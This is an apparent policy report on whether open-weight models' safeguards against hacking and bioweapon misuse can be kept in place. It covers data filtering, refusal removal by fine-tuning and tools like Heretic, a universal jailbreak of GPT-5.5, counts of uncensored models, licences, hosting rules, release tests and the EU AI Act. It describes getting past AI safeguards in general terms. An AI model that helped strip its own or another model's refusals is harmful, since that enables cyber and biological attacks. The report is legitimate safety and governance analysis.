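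Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two defences complement each other. But combining fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence they tested. If a model can search the scientific literature, filtering protects mainly against the misuse of knowledge that is hard to find or piece together.

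Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could make a model "naive", so that it fails to recognise when someone is using it for harm. Filtering the data might therefore weaken the refusals that protect against casual misuse. Whether this happens in practice needs testing, and could depend on how much general knowledge of the danger the filter leaves in place.

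Little of the evidence since then comes from large models in public use. Anthropic also found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities and keep beneficial ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, and its own tests of the model found limited biological risk. But the institute notes that developers have published little about how their filters work or how effective they are. Bengio and colleagues say a major gap in the evidence is how well such measures work in the real world, and add that filtering may also reduce useful abilities.

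### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Text about dangerous biology is fairly distinct from other text, so O'Brien and colleagues could find most of it with a list of technical terms. Most programmers, lawyers or teachers would never notice if a model had been trained without it. A vaccine researcher might, but a developer could offer that researcher a separate model.

Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely and notice where it does something its author did not intend, which is also how it fixes bugs. To write an exploit, it needs to know how programs use memory and how to debug code that fails. Manuals, bug reports and published security fixes teach these skills. Removing enough of this material from the training data to prevent attacks would probably make the model a poor programming assistant, and programming is one of the main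 reasons people use these models.

Missing knowledge is also easier to restore in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker can give the model the target's source code, which contains much of what it needs to know. Tests quickly show whether an exploit works, and a developer or attacker can use the results to train the model further. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on practice tasks of this general kind. Someone trying to restore a model's biological skills can fine-tune it on text, but cannot check most of the answers without a laboratory.

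Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot nevertheless tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. Maier calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits unusually frank for a product launch. The account is also a sign that a Chinese developer may accept some loss of ability for the sake of safety without waiting for proof of harm.

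However, Maier also explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base model had already learned from whatever was in its original data, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the filtered material, so a fairly small amount of further training might restore the lost skill. The reduction also did not prevent the model from completing attacks on AISI's networks, which test a wider set of skills. An independent test of exploit development, before and after an attempt to restore the skill, would show how much protection the reduction provides.

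### Hardware, skill and lost performance

Even if a very large model's safeguards don't last, anyone who wants to misuse it needs powerful computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors, using a compressed version that stores each weight in one byte instead of two. This roughly halves the memory the weights take up. The compressed model reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks, so an attacker could probably make the same saving without losing much ability. Even with the same compression, Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, and fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it.

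People who cannot afford the hardware to run a model can pay a company that hosts it, at prices that are low partly because many customers share the same machines. The company could log or filter their requests, so a criminal who wants privacy has to rent or buy enough hardware for a whole copy of the model. The cost of hardware therefore does more to push attackers towards services that could be regulated than to stop them outright.

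Removing a model's safeguards takes less skill than it used to. Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that it once took "a more informed and persistent" person but is now much easier for an average one. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. The skill and hardware needed to alter the very largest models may delay the first altered copy, but once it exists, most attackers only need to download it.

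Removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at its task, and so less useful to an attacker. The evidence on this is incomplete. The Financial Times tests did not compare the quality of answers before and after removal. CAISI found that jailbreak prompts made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but that finding does not cover changes to the weights. If refusals are a thin layer over intact abilities, careful removal should reduce performance only slightly. Attackers who use the published model unaltered to develop exploits lose no performance.

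### Closed models can lose their safeguards too

Supporters of open publication can fairly object that closed models are not secure either. In one test, the safeguards of a leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did no better than those of many open models. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

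OpenAI then updated its safeguards for everyone who used the model. A configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked, so the case shows only that a closed developer can respond. By contrast, Z.ai and Moonshot could not update the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. Closed developers will miss some misuse, but an attacker who relies on their models could lose access at any time.

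The same holds for a customer who strips a closed model's refusals through fine-tuning, because the altered model stays on the provider's computers.

Distillation is a more serious problem for closed developers. It means training a new model on an existing model's answers so that the new one acquires some of the existing model's abilities. The provider may notice an unusual volume of requests and close the accounts, but it cannot withdraw a distilled model that someone else has already trained. If that model's developer publishes the weights, the closed model's safeguards no longer apply to the copied abilities.

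Safeguards on a closed model's service can still limit which abilities other developers copy from it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. This is the outlet's inference, and a lack of suitable training could explain the result equally well. Even if the inference is right, the protection is temporary, because developers can train the skill directly instead of copying it. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits a month later, after Z.ai had trained it on practice tasks.

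A closed model would lose all its service safeguards if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that some companies' security may not be adequate against the most capable attackers, although they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. They also say that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because their use is monitored.

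## Can licences, hosting sites and developers' own policies keep safeguards in place?

Most open-weight models come with private rules. The developer attaches a licence, the hosting site sets terms for uploads, and some developers promise to test a model before they publish it. A few of these rules forbid people to remove safeguards, but they mainly restrain large companies and rarely affect people who modify models anonymously.

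### What the licences allow

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for ordinary software, long before today's language models. Both let anyone use, change, share and sell the work, as long as those who pass on a copy include the licence and keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that such licences deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications. Someone can therefore strip the refusals from gpt-oss and upload the result without breaching its Apache licence, provided they include the right notices.

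Other licences add a list of forbidden uses. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licences, which the developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted in 2022. Anyone who shares a model under these terms, or a modified copy of it, must hold recipients to the same list. However, these licences generally leave people free to modify the model, so removing its refusals is not in itself a breach.

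Meta's terms for Llama go further. They prohibit work on weapons, malicious code and military uses, and since Llama 3.2 in September 2024 they have also banned intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. At least one widely used licence has therefore prohibited the conduct that, according to the claim, nothing prevents. Read literally, the ban would also cover the Financial Times' experiment on Llama 3.3, which exposed how weak the safeguards were.

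Western developers are now giving up such terms. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have both switched to Apache 2.0, while leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive. Companies that run or fine-tune Kimi K3 for others need a commercial agreement with Moonshot. The licence for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, lists prohibited uses and requires companies above a revenue threshold to have an agreement.

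Z.ai replaced the MIT licence with its own for GLM-5.3. If a company sells access to the model and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Companies this large are identifiable and have a lot to lose, but the clause covers only a few giant cloud companies. Everyone else may run, fine-tune and share the model much as under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an analysis by the Italian company noze.

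### Enforcing a licence against a stranger

Normally only the developer can enforce its licence, and it first has to find whoever modified the model. Meta asks people who download Llama from its official Hugging Face page to identify themselves and accept the terms, but someone planning to modify the model can give a false name or download a copy from someone else's page.

The legal basis for licences is uncertain too. Copyright protects human creative work, but an automated process sets a model's weights, so a court might decide they aren't covered. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, and a contract generally binds only people who accepted its terms.

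If copyright does apply, the developer can ask Hugging Face to take the modified copy down. The uploader can contest the notice, and the developer then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to the *Hugging Face Content Policy* text that ConductAtlas archived in August 2026. The developer would have to sue someone who may live abroad and may have earned nothing from the upload.

No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice in March 2023 against a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first LLaMA model, but that dispute was about distribution. Llama models were later allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that developers often cannot enforce such terms.

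Use restrictions still affect law-abiding organisations. A hospital's lawyers, for example, may advise against using a model whose licence terms are vague. Brand and Lambert make this complaint about GLM-5.3, whose English licence never defines "affiliates". A criminal willing to break into that hospital's network will hardly worry about breaching a contract. The best argument for permissive licences is that a ban nobody enforces mostly burdens people who would have behaved well anyway.

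### What Hugging Face forbids

A hosting site can delete a file without identifying the uploader or winning a lawsuit. Hugging Face's content policy restricts material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as material that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas archived this wording in May 2026 in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face can remove such content and suspend or close the uploader's account.

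These clauses fit a model that its maker advertises as a malware generator, but they fit a general-purpose model without refusals less well, because whoever modified it can say it was designed for fiction, research or authorised security testing. A reading broad enough to cover any model that can write exploits would also cover the original GLM-5.3. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can still moderate models case by case, even if they fall outside the listed categories.

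The policy also requires uploaders to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that their content generates child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas's index describes this as a duty on Australian users. A host can therefore demand precautions before an upload as well as react afterwards, and could write a similar rule for weaponisable capabilities.

Hugging Face might not enforce such a rule strictly. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's policy. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site in July 2026, and seven generated fake nude images without testers having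 to bypass safeguards. If the site misses models whose violations are clear from their file names, it is unlikely to be thorough with language models whose purpose is ambiguous.

Hugging Face's defence is that models are hard to moderate. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that the potential for harmful output grows as models produce more varied content, and says that the company weighs the tensions in each context. GitHub, which hosts much of the software for altering and running models, also judges projects in context. Its rule on AI tools covers sexual abuse material, violent extremism and non-consensual sexual images, but not weapons.

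### Counting the altered copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, has the most detailed count of "uncensored" models, meaning models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. It reports 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Repackaging usually means compressing a model so that it runs on ordinary computers.

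10a Labs searched the site for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. It then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results, of which about 30% were false matches. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The totals count pages, and several pages may hold the same weights.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, in data that run to March 2025. The study used machine learning to identify them from a small set of known examples. 10a Labs found about as many over a longer period, which suggests that the exact figure depends heavily on method. Only 16.5% of the models in the earlier study were labelled as not suitable for every audience, which the study treats as the site's sign of a policy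 violation. Visitors could still download the labelled models.

Production of uncensored models has sped up since then. In November 2025, users began to adopt Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single typed command. Modifiers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. Llama is the most frequently altered Western family in the 10a Labs data, even though Meta's terms ban removing safety measures. Some of those copies, however, derive from versions older than the ban.

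These numbers are a better measure of how common the practice is than of how dangerous it is. About 41% of the entries have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, whereas Kimi K3 has at least 350 times as many. Most of the altered models are therefore far weaker than the ones that broke into simulated networks. They also don't comply with every unsafe request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of them.

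10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and other content that exploits the lack of safeguards. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

### What a takedown achieves

Original uncensored models have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, usually under other people's accounts. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other users made about 1,800 repackaged copies of them. If Hugging Face deleted huihui-ai's account, those copies would remain. Many users also get their models elsewhere. In 43% of the GitHub projects, the instructions mention Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

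The copying is concentrated, though, so the site could remove many copies by acting against a few accounts. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, while more than 1,000 accounts produced the originals. One of the three, Triangle104, had made 936 copies. Its profile and models disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected the data. 10a Labs says the copies persist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many it found or how much harder they had become to find.

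In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 image-generation models made to imitate real people. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the largest alternative site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Roughly nine in ten had not reappeared there, so the deletion probably made many of them harder for casual users to get. The case is only a rough guide to language models, because one that thousands of people want would be more likely to resurface than an imitation of one obscure person.

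Some hosts also sell access to uncensored models of the kind that other hosts delete. Venice.ai, a company that runs models for paying customers, commissioned an uncensored version of a model from the French developer Mistral and reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. It also offers a version of Z.ai's small GLM 4.7 Flash that someone altered with Heretic. Venice could monitor its customers or filter their requests, but no hosting-site rule requires this, and the lack of restrictions is part of its product.

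### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss-120b, which assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI's staff first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, without making it worse at general tasks. They then trained it in biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and in hacking, on puzzles from security competitions.

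The threshold in both fields was OpenAI's "High" capability level, meaning abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The altered model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by one point on that test. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The hacking version also did worse than o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights in August.

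Wallace and colleagues report no change to the model as a result of the test. OpenAI had already roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, but this achieved little, since the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the cut.

If the model had reached High, OpenAI's own policy would have required adequate safeguards before release. Refusals could not have met that requirement, because the test had just removed them. OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private, find a safeguard that was harder to remove, or change its policy, and no outsider could have stopped it from changing the policy.

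Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call the approach sensible but object that it compares a release with existing open-weight models, which keep improving. They also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests, and that hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with its refusals removed have since appeared. OpenAI had anticipated such copies, and its test was meant to show that they would do limited harm. The test remains the most informative of these release checks because it examined the model that attackers could build, which an ordinary test of refusals does not.

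### Meta's thresholds

In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable one of the catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks the framework describes. If a model would help significantly with such an attack but not enough to enable it, Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk.

That is a clearer commitment than OpenAI's test offered, but outsiders cannot tell whether Meta follows it. Two months later, Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the models against the framework, which doesn't commit Meta to publishing one. The public therefore doesn't know what Meta checked or whether it changed anything as a result.

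In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's switch to Apache 2.0 shows that it has not abandoned open models, though it can still withhold its most capable ones. For models under the new licence, it has given up the contractual ban on removing safety measures.

### Z.ai's two weeks

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. It wrote in the model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". During the delay, the company gave vetted security partners early access, evaluated the model with them and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly held back weights for safety reasons.

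Z.ai did not say what result would have stopped the release. It gave an approximate release date when it announced the delay, and published the weights on schedule on August 28. The model card lists capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after the delay. Fasano and colleagues still bypassed the published model's safeguards in most of their attempts.

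Z.ai had also said that it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It can do that on its own service but not on downloaded copies. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged this limit at the time.

The delay also covered only the full 753-billion-parameter model. Shortly before, Z.ai had published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash (about 320 billion parameters) under the plain MIT licence, without the security-review clause. By September 2, users had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze's analysis. The main practical benefit of the delay was therefore a short head start for selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

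### Whom private rules bind

Release policies bind the developer at the point of release, the last time a decision can affect every copy. But the developer writes the policy, judges its own results and can change the terms, and its restraint achieves less if a rival publishes a similar model. Hosts can act against files and accounts without going to court, and a licence like GLM-5.3's can put a condition on the largest hosts. But hosts' rules apply only on their own sites, and a host that profits from uncensored models has little reason to adopt any.

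Someone who publishes an altered model under a permissive licence usually breaks none of the developer's rules. Where stricter rules apply, the realistic penalty for breaking them is a deleted page or account. That could matter to the few accounts that repackage thousands of models, because they depend on being easy to find. Licences and company policies have little effect on someone who downloads an altered copy and runs it at home.

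## What does the EU AI Act require of those who publish or modify weights?

The EU's 2024 AI Act binds any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whereas licences and company policies are largely voluntary. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks, even if they give the weights away. Someone who removes a model's refusals and shares the altered copy has almost no duties under the Act.

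The Act's rules for models, in Chapter V, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later, but made only one change to Chapter V, which was to remove the Commission's power to give a voluntary code of practice legal validity across the EU.

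### Which models and publishers the Act covers

Chapter V applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers would find this definition hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model usually counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computing, so the category includes models small enough to run on a laptop. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold, and another 126 that might be.

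The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even if its training took ten times as much computing. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Posting weights on a public site in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing them on the market, even if they are free. The developer's location makes no difference. When Z.ai uploads a model to Hugging Face, Z.ai is the provider, and Hugging Face takes on none of the provider's duties by hosting the file.

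### What the open-source exemption removes

Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

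Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from having to supply documentation and appoint a representative. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, shows that the exemption still does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, under any licence |
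|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, testing for and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

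The exemption matters less for weaponisable capabilities than critics of open models might expect, because Chapter V doesn't require safeguards against misuse for closed models below the systemic-risk category either. The developer of such a model must document its testing methods and results, but no rule requires the tests to cover hacking or weapons. The main safety loss from the exemption is that authorities cannot demand this documentation from open-source developers.

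According to the Commission, the exemption exists because open-source models support research and economic growth, and because publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to achieve. The copyright and data-summary duties remain because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

### Licences that qualify

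To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, such as limiting the model to research, forbidding redistribution, or requiring an extra licence once a service exceeds a set number of users. A developer can also lose the exemption by offering the model only on its own website and showing visitors paid advertisements there.

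The Apache 2.0 licence of OpenAI's gpt-oss passes this test. Meta's Llama licences fail it because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Moonshot's Kimi K3 terms would probably fail too, because companies must sign a commercial agreement before they run the model for others. Z.ai's security review for very large companies that sell access to GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. The Commission accepts safety terms that restrict dangerous uses if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria, but Z.ai's clause selects companies by revenue, which is a poor measure of danger.

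A licence term that bans removing safeguards is hard to reconcile with these conditions. The Commission's guidelines allow safety terms on how people use a model, but they define modification as a right to alter the model freely, without payment "or other restrictions". They don't discuss bans on removing safeguards, so it is unclear whether a model with such a ban can qualify for the exemption. A cautious developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to leave the ban out.

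The Commission allows developers to verify users' identities before a download without losing the open-source exemption, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A developer could therefore record who first received the weights. That record would not show who received later copies, because the licence must let recipients pass the weights on.

### Why the exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP

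The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

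The Commission's reasons for the exemption don't apply to these models. Published weights may tell outsiders more about a model, but they don't reduce the harm it could do. Recital 112 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the legal articles, adds that a developer may find it harder to take the required measures after an open-source release. The Act therefore requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects developers to estimate this before the main training run begins. The Commission can then raise concerns while the weights are still private, but nothing in Chapter V obliges the developer to wait for its approval before publishing.

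A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent, so a developer could not escape Article 55 by pointing to refusal training.

The Act defines the relevant abilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. An open-weight model that can do what the leading closed model did a year earlier might no longer be among the most advanced, even though a hospital whose software had not changed would be just as vulnerable to it. The case for a moving standard is that such a model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. That argument works if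 the older models' weights are also public, but not if they are closed models whose providers apply safeguards.

### What the compute threshold misses

The Commission uses training compute mainly because developers can estimate it in advance with simple arithmetic. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token of training text, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

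DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A model with 40 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens. Efficient design can therefore keep a strong model below the threshold, in which case the systemic-risk obligations apply only if the Commission notices the model and designates it.

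Distillation widens this gap, because a developer does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. The developer does have to count the compute used to generate private training data with a model, but this may be far less than the original training took. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and says it may change its approach. For hacking, a direct test such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks would be more informative, but a developer could run it only after most of the training, too late for early notice.

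### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, in RGPD's unofficial copy of the text, requires developers to evaluate such models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. The European Commission explains that they must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

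The European Commission expects this work to continue for as long as the model is in use. That is difficult with published weights because the developer cannot see how people use their copies. The developer may learn of a serious incident only from the press or the police, and only if someone identifies the model involved.

Article 55 leaves the details to a voluntary code. Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess. Two of them are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and help with large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits. In both cases signatories have to consider whether the model makes an attack possible for more people or makes its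 effects worse. (The other two are loss of human control over AI and harmful manipulation.)

The Code has no separate rules for open-weight models, but several of its measures depend on how a developer releases the model. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, to a degree that suits the release. The Code's list of possible measures includes filtering training data, and keeping the weights private at first while widening access in stages. Evaluators should also draw out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, including by fine-tuning it if the weights are published. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is close to what the Code describes.

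Read strictly, this standard is demanding for a model that is good at hacking, because no developer has shown that a built-in safeguard against cyber misuse survives fine-tuning. The developer would have to show that the model's abilities pose an acceptable risk without safeguards, or keep the weights private. For biological risks, the developer could also rely on filtered training data.

The Code's weak point is that signatories set their own acceptable risk levels. They put these levels in a written framework, apply them, and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office can challenge their reasoning, but the Code sets no fixed limit for it to enforce, such as a maximum success rate on a simulated network. A developer who thinks the benefits to defenders are large can set a more permissive level than one who does not.

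The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts a model from all the security measures if a more capable one is already available for download. Both rules follow from the idea of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download the same one or a more capable one.

### Who has signed

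The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included several companies that publish weights: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and France's Mistral. xAI, which has also published weights, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list, so Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make today's most capable open-weight models for hacking, were absent.

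A company that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by the Act. If it has a systemic-risk model, it must show the AI Office in another way that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine in recognition of the steps they have taken. These incentives are strongest for a company with large sales in Europe and weaker for a developer whose weights reach European users through other companies' websites and servers.

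### Someone who removes the refusals

A person who modifies a model can become its provider under the Act, with duties of their own. The European Commission thinks this should happen only when the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

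Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier would become a provider above 10^25 FLOP. Now suppose that someone retrains the model's 40 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with harmful requests:

6 × 40 billion × 10 million = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about four million times less than the limit. The modifier would need roughly 42 trillion tokens to reach it, more text than most developers use to train a model from scratch. Tools such as Heretic, which alter the weights directly, may need even less training compute than the example.

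Much more ambitious attackers would also stay below the limit. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. At $2 an hour for an H100, a common AI processor, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at typical efficiency. This is a fourteenth of the limit in the example, and enough to train a model extensively in hacking or biology.

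If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission instead uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP), or a third of 10^23 FLOP if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. Even the smaller figure is more than ten thousand times the compute the example required.

Someone who removes the refusals from a published model and uploads the result therefore doesn't normally have to notify the Commission, test the altered copy or keep any safeguard in place. If they crossed the limit with an ordinary general-purpose model, they would mainly have to document the changes and the new training data. Only someone who crossed it with a systemic-risk model would take on the duties of Article 55.

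The Commission could argue that someone who removes a capable model's only protection becomes a provider, even if doing so takes very little computing. The one-third test is only indicative, and the underlying principle includes a significant change in systemic risk, which fairly describes removing that protection. But the Commission's published answers to common questions describe modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third, so a company could reasonably object that it had relied on them. A hobbyist who shares a copy for free could also dispute that this is a commercial activity, which is a condition of being a provider.

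The Commission set a high limit so that people can adapt models without hiring lawyers. Otherwise, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes, or a start-up that trains one in Estonian, would face rules written for companies with billion-euro budgets. The Commission also set the limit relative to the original model's training, to treat people who adapt large and small models equally. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

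Compute is a sensible measure of how much a model could have learned from further training, but a bad measure of lost safeguards, because removing refusals takes so little of it. A rule based on the removal of safeguards would fit the danger better, though it would mainly affect identifiable businesses such as Venice.ai, which could hardly avoid a regulator if it wanted European customers for its uncensored models.

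The Commission justifies new duties for large modifications partly on the ground that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how these modifications change the systemic risk. But removing refusals is cheap, common and foreseeable. A developer of a systemic-risk model who ignored it would have trouble defending its risk assessment, especially since the Code mentions fine-tuning attacks by name. The Act therefore addresses the removal of safeguards mainly through the duties it places on the developer before publication.

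### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now require a provider to hand over information and can evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also request that a provider take steps to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The €15 million ceiling applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

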